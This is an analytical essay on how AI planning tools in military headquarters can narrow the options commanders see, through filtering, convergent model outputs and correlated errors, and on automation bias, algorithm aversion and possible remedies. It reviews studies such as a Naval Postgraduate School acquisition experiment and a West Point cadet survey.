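A commander who sees three convoy plans can reject all of them but cannot tell from the briefing whether anyone considered a relief corridor. An option can disappear before anyone weighs it in three ways: no person or machine generated it, the software generated it but filtered it out before display, or every model and every staff produced the same plan, so that a second opinion only repeated the first. Somebody could look up the record of a filtered option, but an option that was never generated leaves no record. When several models agree, planners can easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

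### Options that nobody generates

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a crisis exercise with trainee Army strategists in July 2025. The students had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack and could use Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool. Their proposals left out Taiwan, and the tool's output did not mention it either. The lead facilitator noticed and said that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

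The exercise does not support Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, however they are prompted. Taiwan is among the most written-about subjects in relations between the two countries, so it must have appeared many times in the model's training data. A question such as "Which regional interests do these proposals ignore?" might have been enough to bring it up, but Wilcox and Metcalf do not report that anyone asked it. The students had the same blind spot independently of the model. The exercise does suggest that a tool working from a scenario and a staff's own papers may stay within them. If every document that the island's planners load is about shipping, the tool may not mention diplomats.

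### The triage trap

Filtering is a different problem, because the option exists but never reaches the commander. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) uses the title phrase to describe AI determining which options the commander sees. Talbert is an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command.

Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system displays a single "best" target, and the commander can only approve or reject it.

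On the island, a program might generate 40 plans, rank them by expected tonnage delivered, and show the top three, all of them convoys. The corridor might rank twelfth because the program does not count cargo that depends on the adversary's consent. A commander who was sceptical of all three convoys would still not have the corridor as an option. Training officers to doubt recommendations would not solve this, so Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternatives or uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

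Human staffs also cut the list of options to three, but the officers who argued for the rejected options know what was dropped, and one of them can tell the commander. If a ranking formula makes the cut, there may be no officer who knows which options it removed.

Talbert's evidence for the trap is weaker than the argument. One example is press reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators reportedly spent little time reviewing each proposed target. Talbert acknowledges that these accounts are politically contested. Another example comes from the 2003 Iraq war, when crews of Patriot air-defence missiles trusted their system's classifications and helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft. Talbert concedes that those crews could see the contradicting evidence, so they misjudged an option that was visible to them.

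The clearest case comes from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras when a role-player left by a side exit with head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst found the role-player by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that somebody had left the building. All these cases involve targets and short deadlines, whereas a campaign staff has days and could ask to see the other 37 plans if it knew they existed.

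### Measuring the range

Counting plans is a poor way to judge how wide a range a tool offers. A better measure is Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of information:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Here *p* is the share of plans of one kind, and the sum runs over all the kinds. A kind with no plans adds nothing. *H* is zero when every plan is of the same kind and reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, when the plans divide evenly among *k* kinds. Dividing *H* by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1.

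Suppose a tool produces nine convoy plans and one airlift plan for the island. Then *H* = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. Dividing by 2, the maximum for four kinds of plan, gives a score of about 0.23. The last column below gives the chance that a commander shown three of the plans at random sees only convoys.

| Convoys, airlifts, port repairs, corridors | Diversity score | Chance that all three are convoys |
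|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 9,990, 10, 0, 0 | 0.006 | 99.7% |

The tool in the bottom row produced 10,000 plans but offers the least choice. If it had produced only convoy schedules, even all 64 million possible ones, it would score exactly zero. The 300 options per problem in the DASH trials therefore don't by themselves show a wide range of choice.

The score depends on who defines the kinds. If a staff counted each of the four sea routes as a separate kind, a set of convoys spread evenly over the routes would score 1. The measure also ignores quality. A staff that picked enough plans at random would score close to 1, so a high score is desirable only if the plans are worth considering.

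### The Naval Postgraduate School study

The most direct comparison of human and AI diversity in defence planning concerns a missile purchase. In *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*, a project for the Naval Postgraduate School, Last (2026) gave eight AI models a decision that 31 acquisition professionals, who manage weapons programmes, had already faced in a survey.

The Joint Common Missile was a real programme, intended for three types of helicopter and a fighter jet. Respondents had to choose whether to develop the whole missile in one step or start with a simpler version and improve it in two or three increments. The programme office expected development to take 48 months and each missile to cost between $108,000 and $120,000. Independent estimators expected 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. The overall technical risk was medium to high.

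Each model answered the same prompt 30 times, in a new session each time, which gave 240 runs.

| Respondents | Single step | Two increments | Three increments | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 7 | 13 | 11 | 0.97 |
| Seven models, 210 runs | 210 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 runs | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0.56 |
| All eight models, 240 runs | 231 | 9 | 0 | 0.15 |

In 96 per cent of runs, the AI chose the single-step plan, while 77 per cent of the professionals chose an incremental one. The actual outcome supported the professionals' choice. The armed services approved the single-step plan in 2004 but cancelled it six months later, and its successor, which started with a simpler missile, was fielded.

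Seven of the models also accepted the programme office's schedule and cost in every run. Last thinks they followed the majority of the documents. The draft baseline, the requirements and the funding plan all supported the office's figures, and only the independent estimate differed. American law requires that estimate as a check on optimistic programme offices, but the models gave it no more weight than any other document. The island's planners could have the same problem if ten documents listed the port's capacity as 600 tonnes and one note reported a broken crane.

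The outlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the independent estimate more weight. In 15 of the 21 runs where it chose the single step, it still adopted the longer schedule. Its nine incremental answers scored highest in the study on Last's rubric, which assessed, among other things, the use of risk data and the handling of conflicting evidence. The larger Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, chose the single step every time, as did both ChatGPT models, although only one of them reasoned at length before answering. Last suggests that architecture and size made the difference, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

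The comparison with people is seriously flawed because the professionals, who were students on a master's course, had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in increments before they answered the survey. The models had no such preparation, which could account for much of the gap between 77 per cent and 4 per cent. The human answers also come from a survey published in 2020, and one missile programme is a narrow basis for conclusions about planning in general.

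Last's significance tests also exaggerate the certainty of the result, because they treat the 240 runs as separate respondents. Thirty runs of one model are more like one officer answering the same question thirty times. It is fairer to count the eight models as eight respondents, each of which usually chose the single step. The result is lopsided even on this smaller count. If eight professionals had answered independently, each with a 23 per cent chance of choosing that step, all eight would have chosen it about seven times in a million.

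A more basic limit is that the study gave the models all three strategies. It therefore measures which one a model recommends when allowed only one answer, not how many options the model could suggest. A staff that asked for the best case for each strategy would presumably have received all three. The danger arises when a headquarters asks for one recommendation and treats it as the result of a wide search.

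The professionals' score of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation, because random answers would have scored about the same. Last found that they used the risk data inconsistently. For example, many postponed the missile's seeker, but fewer postponed the warhead, which carried more risk. Although the group's choices were spread almost evenly over the options, none of the 31 proposed a first version like the successful one the services eventually built, with a simpler seeker, an existing warhead and motor, and only two types of helicopter.

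### How alike the models are

The seven models that always agreed came from five companies in three countries, so the cause is unlikely to be one developer's habits. Research on business advice has found a similar pattern. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common dilemmas to leading models while varying the company's circumstances. The models usually favoured making a product distinctive over competing on price, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short. Levina (2026) writes that this pattern held across thousands of simulations, almost regardless of context. A military equivalent might be a model that recommended "integrated, multi-domain" operations to every commander, including those who didn't need them.

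Different AI models tend to give similar answers to general open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Across 100 questions, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the models share training data or were trained on text written by other models, but could not confirm either because companies keep the details secret.

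These percentages come from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts so that software can compare them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show that the method can overstate how alike two answers are. One pair of answers scored 0.85, but human readers gave it only 2 out of 5 for similarity. Any two answers to the same question share a topic, and embeddings are very sensitive to topic. A convoy plan and a corridor plan might score as similar because both are about feeding an island.

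Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures. Between 2024 and 2026 each model became more repetitive, but the models grew less like one another on most of the measures that changed. Many of the lasting differences were in vocabulary, layout, openings and closings, while the broad meaning stayed similar. A planning staff that asked three models for a convoy plan could therefore get three plans that look like the work of different people but are much the same in substance.

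Models do differ in their decisions about war. Those in Payne's nuclear-crisis games had distinct styles, and he cites earlier research that found the same across nearly 32,000 decisions in simpler games. In that research, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested models on 128 versions of a decision about military intervention. The models varied widely in how willing they were to intervene, but they relied on much the same considerations, especially public support at home and the chance of victory. A staff that consulted several models might therefore get conflicting advice on whether to intervene without being prompted to consider any new questions.

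### What happens to groups that use AI for ideas

Planners don't have to adopt a model's suggestions, so studies need to measure its effect on people separately from the range of its suggestions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people thought up gifts, toys and new uses for household objects. Judges rated the ideas people developed with ChatGPT as more creative, but those ideas overlapped more with one another. In the toy task, only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with all of the ideas people developed without it. The review also describes a study of 52,000 chess players, who improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves.

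Both results have the same cause. If a tool gives every officer the same good idea, each officer's work improves, but the group's ideas become less varied. A staff that judged each planner's work separately would notice the improvement and miss the loss of variety.

The way people use an AI tool greatly affects how varied their ideas are. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers produced metaphors alone, from ideas the AI supplied, or with the AI refining their own ideas. The group's metaphors became less varied when writers started from the AI's ideas, but stayed varied when the AI refined theirs. This is another reason for the island's planners to write down their own ideas before they consult the model.

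How far this applies to military staffs is uncertain. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) warns that some of the best-known evidence comes from everyday tasks designed to test individual creativity. Unlike military planners, people designing toys don't answer to a commander, follow doctrine or face an enemy. Officers with similar schooling may also start with less varied ideas than members of the public, in which case there is less variety for AI to reduce.

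### The case that AI widens the range

Human staffs also fixate on a few options when they work without AI. The strategists who left out Taiwan did so without AI, and an airman in the DASH trials considered a satellite only because a tool suggested it. AI is therefore best compared with the staff that would otherwise do the work, which may be twelve tired officers with three days to finish it.

Researchers can test this in mathematics, where one problem can have several distinct solutions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted the strategies that four models found for 80 problems and compared them with human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community. The community had found 217 strategies, while Gemini found 184, DeepSeek 152, GPT 151 and Claude 110, so each model had a narrower range than the people did. But each model also found strategies that were absent from the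 human collection. Gemini found 34 of these, DeepSeek 24, GPT 21 and Claude 10.

That comparison is demanding because it measures each model against a whole community's accumulated work. A planning group is much smaller, and a model might well cover more kinds of plan than the group's members know. The review of AI and jobs also mentions research in which simple automated agents helped groups of people make new associations and find more innovative ideas.

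An AI tool can give one staff options it lacked and still make plans more alike if every staff uses it. A single headquarters with a weak planning group would probably benefit, but an alliance whose headquarters all consult the same tool could end up with less variety overall, even if each headquarters felt better informed.

### Remedies in the software

Consulting several models widens the range of options less than one might expect, especially if the models tend to leave out the same ones. Suppose each of three models leaves out the relief corridor 80 per cent of the time. All three would leave it out 51 per cent of the time if their omissions were independent, and 80 per cent of the time if they always made the same omission.

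Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A military that bought the two most accurate models might therefore get less variety than it expected.

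Combining several models' answers by majority vote can discard the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98 per cent of the questions. If fourteen models recommended a convoy and one recommended the corridor, a vote would discard the corridor, the most useful answer. Software that consults several models should therefore show the dissenting answers. Voting is even less suitable for campaign planning because campaigns, unlike legal questions, usually have no correct answer.

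*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* supports mixing models with different tendencies, by analogy with diverse teams of diplomats. This is plausible because models differ so much in aggression, but the study did not compare a mix of models with a single model or with people playing the same game.

A staff can also require dissimilar plans, and simply asking for variety helps. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models produced more varied analogies when the prompt told them to be diverse. There seems to be a limit to how much variety can be added, though. In the metaphor experiment, researchers tried to imitate the human writers by using personas based on their real backgrounds, three families of models, other languages and more random output, but every simulated group was still less varied than every human one. Increasing the randomness further produced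 broken text.

Somebody also has to check that the plans differ, and an AI judge needs a strict definition of difference to do this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model whether two solutions to a mathematical problem use different strategies. The prompt also counts solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in a crucial intermediate step. By that standard, two convoy plans with different escorts might count as different. The island's planners could use a blunter rule, for instance that at least one plan must work without ships and at least one without force. Like the diversity terms in an optimiser, such a rule produces only the kinds of difference that its author thought of. A model may also satisfy the rule with a weak plan that nobody would choose.

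Another remedy is a red-team agent, a second AI that criticises the plan. Last proposes one that would question a plan using independent cost estimates, past failures and risk data, but has not tested it. Shared errors are a problem here too. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A critic would probably be more useful if it had different documents from the first agent. If the planners gave it the diplomat's cable and the harbourmaster's spreadsheet, it could object to the convoy for reasons the first agent could not have known. They would also have to ask it which kinds of plan were missing, since an agent that only criticises convoy plans will tend to improve them rather than suggest alternatives.

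Talbert's duty to show alternatives is the only remedy that directly addresses filtering. A tool could list every kind of plan it dropped, with one line explaining why: "Relief corridor: ranked twelfth; no credit for cargo that needs the adversary's consent." An officer could read four such lines in less than a minute and see that the ranking rule had removed the corridor because information was missing. A list of all 37 rejected plans would make that line hard to find, so the tool has to group them first, and the grouping could itself hide something. The tool also can't list an option it never generated.

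These remedies work best in combination, because each acts at a different point. An instruction to vary the plans affects what the model generates, a record of rejected options shows what was filtered out, and documents that other headquarters lack give a staff a reason to reach a different answer. No published trial has measured whether any of these remedies changes the options that reach a commander.

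### Why predictable plans help an enemy

A narrow range of options does extra harm in war because the opponent is trying to guess the plan. Game theorists study this with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two players secretly divide equal forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. No fixed division is safe, because an opponent who knows it can abandon the battlefield where you are strongest and use the forces saved to beat you narrowly everywhere else.

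In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of this game between language models and more than 200 people, with each player dividing 100 units among nine battlefields. The winner of the first two tournaments put 85 units on five battlefields and almost conceded the other four. This division beats an even split of 11 units each by five battlefields to four. The models tended to submit simple, stereotyped divisions, and people outperformed them, even in a third tournament with equal numbers of human and AI entries.

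The entries date from late 2025, and a current model could write a program to calculate a better mixture of divisions. The human players barely changed their strategies when models joined the game, so they did not win by studying how the models played. An enemy staff would have much more reason to study this.

An adversary could predict the allies' plan without a spy by describing the island to a commercial model, asking a thousand times how the allies should supply it, and counting the answers. If 90 per cent sent a convoy through the northern strait, the adversary would know where to station its patrol boats. In Last's study, some American models chose the same strategy in every run. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, also chose that strategy in all 30 of its runs, so anyone with a copy of Qwen could have predicted the American models' choice.

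That prediction was easy because every model received the same prompt with the same three choices. A real adversary would not have the allies' classified documents or know what their planners had asked. Private information makes plans harder to predict if the model uses it. The models in the business study gave much the same advice whatever the circumstances, which suggests that a planning model may not use it.

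Enemies can also exploit predictable attention. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment. The side that fell for them reportedly lost about half its force. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that if commands across an armed force share the same AI architecture, they lose the differences in thinking that help somebody notice a deception. Their argument is theoretical, but a decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others, leaving no headquarters to question it.

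Gallitelli lists predictable results among the unsolved weaknesses of AI in military planning. Choosing at random among several good plans would help, as it did for the supply routes in Černý and colleagues' simulations, but a staff must first have several good plans. Some plans lose nothing by being predictable, such as the relief corridor, which works only if the adversary knows that the ships are coming.

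The island's planners could use the adversary's method themselves. They could run a freely available model on their own secure network, give it only what the adversary is likely to know, and count how often each answer comes up. If most of the answers were convoys through the northern strait in the first week, the planners would have a reasonable estimate of what the adversary expected, and a reason to look harder at the southern route, the airlift and the corridor.

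## How planners respond to a machine's recommendation

Suppose the software does show officers at the island's headquarters the relief corridor, listed third after two convoys. They may accept the top plan because the software ranked it first, which is automation bias. They may also reject a good plan because a machine produced it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Their thinking may stay close to the first plan they read, and its wording may make it seem safer or riskier than it is.

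Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. An officer might schedule the recommended 600 tonnes a day through the smaller port even though a colleague has mentioned the broken crane. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Nobody asks about cranes, for instance, because the display shows no warning.

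Anchoring is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a logistics officer thinks the island could manage on 700 tonnes a day, the tool's figure is 1,000, and the officer settles on 850. The weight the officer gave to the tool is:

*(final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate) = 150 / 300 = 0.5*

An officer who estimates 700, sees the tool's figure of 1,000 and settles on 850 has moved halfway towards the tool's figure. This may be sensible if the tool has better data, but it is anchoring if the officer would have moved just as far towards an arbitrary figure. Nobody can calculate how much weight the officer gave the tool's figure unless the officer recorded the 700 before seeing the 1,000. Otherwise, 850 looks like the officer's own opinion.

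A commander may react differently to "nineteen ships in twenty arrive" than to "one ship in twenty sinks with its crew", though both describe the same convoy. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that such framing effects in decision-support tools can undermine careful judgement. Jang and colleagues have designed an experiment that presents military scenarios in positive or negative terms, and in jargon or in language simplified by AI. They predict that positive, simplified versions will produce more compliance and less mental effort. If these hypotheses are right, plain language would make officers more willing to go along with bad plans as well as good ones.

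### Checking a plan and building one

A planner building a convoy plan has to fill in the port's capacity, so he or she calls the harbourmaster and learns about the crane. If the planner is instead checking a finished plan, "600 tonnes a day" is already in the table. The planner can multiply it by 60 days and confirm the total of 36,000 tonnes, but nothing in the plan prompts a call to the harbourmaster. War on the Rocks describes reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed as a fundamentally different mental task from building one, and expects the problem to grow as better models support weak assumptions with more persuasive reasoning.

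Some plans are easier to check than to build. An officer can confirm in a minute that a schedule never sends three groups of freighters into the port at once, though writing that schedule by hand might take a day. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that a system's explanations help only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone and users have a real incentive to look closely. The schedule meets the first condition, but a paragraph explaining why the adversary will not fire on the convoy does not, because checking it means redoing the analysis of the adversary.

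### The West Point study

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in future Army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were no older than 25.

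Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After recording an answer, the participant usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The main results come from the easier pictures, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

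| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all cases counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all cases counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the public did little better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. After these adjustments, the cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI.

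Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this is less certain. They say the analysis covers cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their table seems to include nearly every case with AI advice, even those where the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets saw five easy pictures each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 cases. The table has 516. If it does include cases of agreement, the 44 per cent figure greatly overstates how often cadets turned down good advice. The finding about wrong advice is sounder, because a participant could switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

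The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to advisers that had been extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. The public reacted about equally to extensively tested advisers and those still being tested.

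Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also mostly men and all from one academy, and they answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. A comparison with untrained cadets would have been more informative.

The task is very different from planning, because an aircraft is either hostile or not, and the picture contained the evidence. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, whereas the broken crane would cause an error of omission. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and the same caution applies to reassuring results.

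### Soldiers who distrust the machine

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested a replica of a working targeting system and found no automation bias. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

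Closing the gap means that people treated the software more like a human analyst, but they did not necessarily get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation that made people more likely to approve both kinds would reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI made no detectable difference to decisions about whether to shoot. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets twelve short video clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets seemed to rely on what they saw for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

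In the Australian experiment and the easier West Point rounds, people could see what they were judging. A campaign planner cannot see the northern strait and may depend on the same software for the picture of the strait and the plan for crossing it. That makes the planner less able to overrule the tool. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Planners may therefore scrutinize a tool less as it improves.

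Senior officers are wary, at least in principle. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI technologies for a large war, each with a random combination of nine features. Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each feature changed the rating.

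| Feature of the technology | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

On the original scale, the drop is about 1.2 points for civilian deaths and less than 0.4 for full autonomy. It made little difference whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China and Russia had it too. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

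Lushenko takes the results as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured stated trust, which is a poor guide to what a tired officer does with a finished plan an hour before a briefing, and it did not reproduce the stress of a crisis. The scenario also described Army forces using a new technology, not software that proposes a campaign plan. Lushenko thinks the same attitudes probably apply to campaign planning and strategy, and invites sceptics to repeat the survey with scenarios written for those levels.

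An officer who is wary of a good tool can end up with more failed plans than one who accepts everything it recommends. Suppose 95 of a tool's 100 recommendations are sound, but only half of the officer's own plans are. Accepting every recommendation produces five failures. If the officer rejects all five bad recommendations but also 20 good ones, 12 or 13 of the 25 replacements will fail. Wariness helps when the officer is more reliable than the tool. If 60 of the 100 recommendations and 80 per cent of the officer's plans are sound, rejecting all 40 bad recommendations and 20 good ones cuts the failures from 40 to 12. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Nobody has measured whether officers or AI tools are better at choosing among a convoy, an airlift and a negotiation.

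### Why a human in the loop may give little protection

Experiments test individuals, but officers in a headquarters also work under deadlines, standing orders and superiors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to the user, the system's design and the organisation's rules. They conclude that requiring a person to approve what the machine proposes, known as having a "human in the loop", cannot prevent all errors.

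The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. Tesla later added more prominent alerts to two million cars, and regulators then began investigating whether the change worked. Planners could ignore a warning box on a campaign plan just as easily.

The British Post Office's accounting software, which was not AI, reported money missing from branch accounts, and this led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People in authority found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the system was wrong. A harbourmaster who contradicts the port capacity listed in Maven might meet the same disbelief from a military organisation, even if the planner who takes the call is open-minded.

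People can also make errors when they have the final decision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army's Patriot missile system, whose procedures favoured the machine, with the Navy's Aegis combat system, whose procedures favoured the human. Errors occurred with both, with Patriot in Iraq and with Aegis in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected the system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot it down.

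*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) calls the human in the loop a "false sense of security" and describes a case where the person should not intervene. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they can. The Navy has seen that computer do this many times, but no planning tool has a comparable record of keeping blockaded islands supplied.

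Approval also requires time and attention. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that a person in the loop may not understand the system well enough or act quickly enough to intervene. They suggest treating judgement as a limited resource. If the island's commander has already approved 40 minor changes to the sailing schedule that morning, they may spend only ten seconds on the next change, even if it moves the convoy from the southern route into the strait.

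### Support for a commander's intuition

Karina Vold, of the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, argues that AI could strengthen commanders' judgement. She starts from a 2022 study by Sjøgren, who interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they make the key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. By intuition, Vold means an expert's ability to take in a complex situation quickly and recognise what matters in it, as a radiologist does with an X-ray.

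Vold proposes three kinds of support. When time is short, software could compare many possible courses of action and leave the staff a few to develop. It could draw diagrams and make predictions that help a commander picture how an operation might unfold. Wearable devices could warn commanders when they are too tired to think clearly, though Vold cautions that such monitoring could become coercive surveillance.

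Software that shortlists plans risks the triage trap, but diagrams and predictions look more useful. An animated map of the 60 days might show ships queuing outside the smaller port. A commander who had seen a congested harbour before would know what that meant, but would still need to ask what the map left out.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust intuition. Daniel Kahneman, whose research on biases Vold discusses, favoured checking it with structured procedures or algorithms. Vold replies that commanders cannot avoid intuition in urgent and uncertain situations, so it is better to sharpen it. By her own account, intuition develops through deliberate practice in a particular field, freedom to fail safely, and attention to why a plan worked. But few commanders have ever had to supply a blockaded island, for example. Simulations could give commanders practice, though they would partly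 be learning how the simulator behaves. Vold offers these ideas as possibilities and does not endorse putting them into use.

Wood and Rebera also defend intuition, for a different reason. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who may lawfully be attacked, but still miss reasons not to attack. In planning, a tool might correctly rate a convoy as lawful and feasible, while an officer senses that sailing it on the adversary's national day would be a needless provocation. Nobody could list all such considerations in advance. Their argument depends on officers having well-trained judgement, but a good planning tool may remove much of the work that trains it.

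### Lost skill and smaller staffs

Officers learn to judge plans partly by making them. A captain who has calculated fuel for ten airlifts will probably notice when an eleventh lacks fuel for the flight home. If software produces the estimates and drafts, the captain may reach a senior post having only read them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a feedback loop in which people hand more of their reasoning to a system as it improves, and so become less able to do the work or to oversee the system. Dobos and colleagues discuss the same concern about ethical decisions, which they call "moral deskilling". Both warnings are plausible, but neither work measures a loss of skill in planners.

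Cutting staff would make any such loss more serious. War on the Rocks favours smaller headquarters because they can disperse and move more easily and give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect. It recommends cutting most heavily among people who produce information and least among those with the experience to challenge it. But many officers gain that experience by producing information. A headquarters that keeps its experts and drops their juniors may do well for several years and then have nobody to replace the experts.

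Small staffs are also fragile. Suppose a planning group covers six specialities with two officers each, and each officer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being out of action. The chance that at least one speciality has nobody left is about 6 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent if each speciality has only one officer. AI could fill in for a missing specialist, but only while the network is working.

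If the network fails, the remaining officers have to plan by hand. Work that takes twelve officers three days would take six officers six days, if it divides evenly and they still know how to do it, but the island's headquarters has only three days. War on the Rocks warns that data quality will degrade in a war with a capable enemy, so a staff should expect this problem. It also reports that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among officers. Such officers have the most to gain from a good tool, but they would also be the least likely to notice that an enemy was feeding it decoys.

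### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies on the human side have been proposed but not tested. The Israeli researchers did test more detailed information on military personnel, though in targeting rather than campaign planning. The West Point study indirectly supports training.

Besides noting down their own ideas first, planners could draft at least one whole option before opening the tool. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) argues for this in nuclear safety, where a reviewer who routinely sees AI output before forming an independent judgement gradually starts to review differently and may not notice the change. On the island, an hour's sketching might produce the airlift or the corridor before the tool showed anyone a convoy. The drawbacks are that it takes an hour and that people become attached to their own ideas. Everyone in the West Point study answered before receiving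 advice, so the study cannot show whether doing so helped. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. Committing to an answer first could protect people from bad advice but also make them slower to accept good advice.

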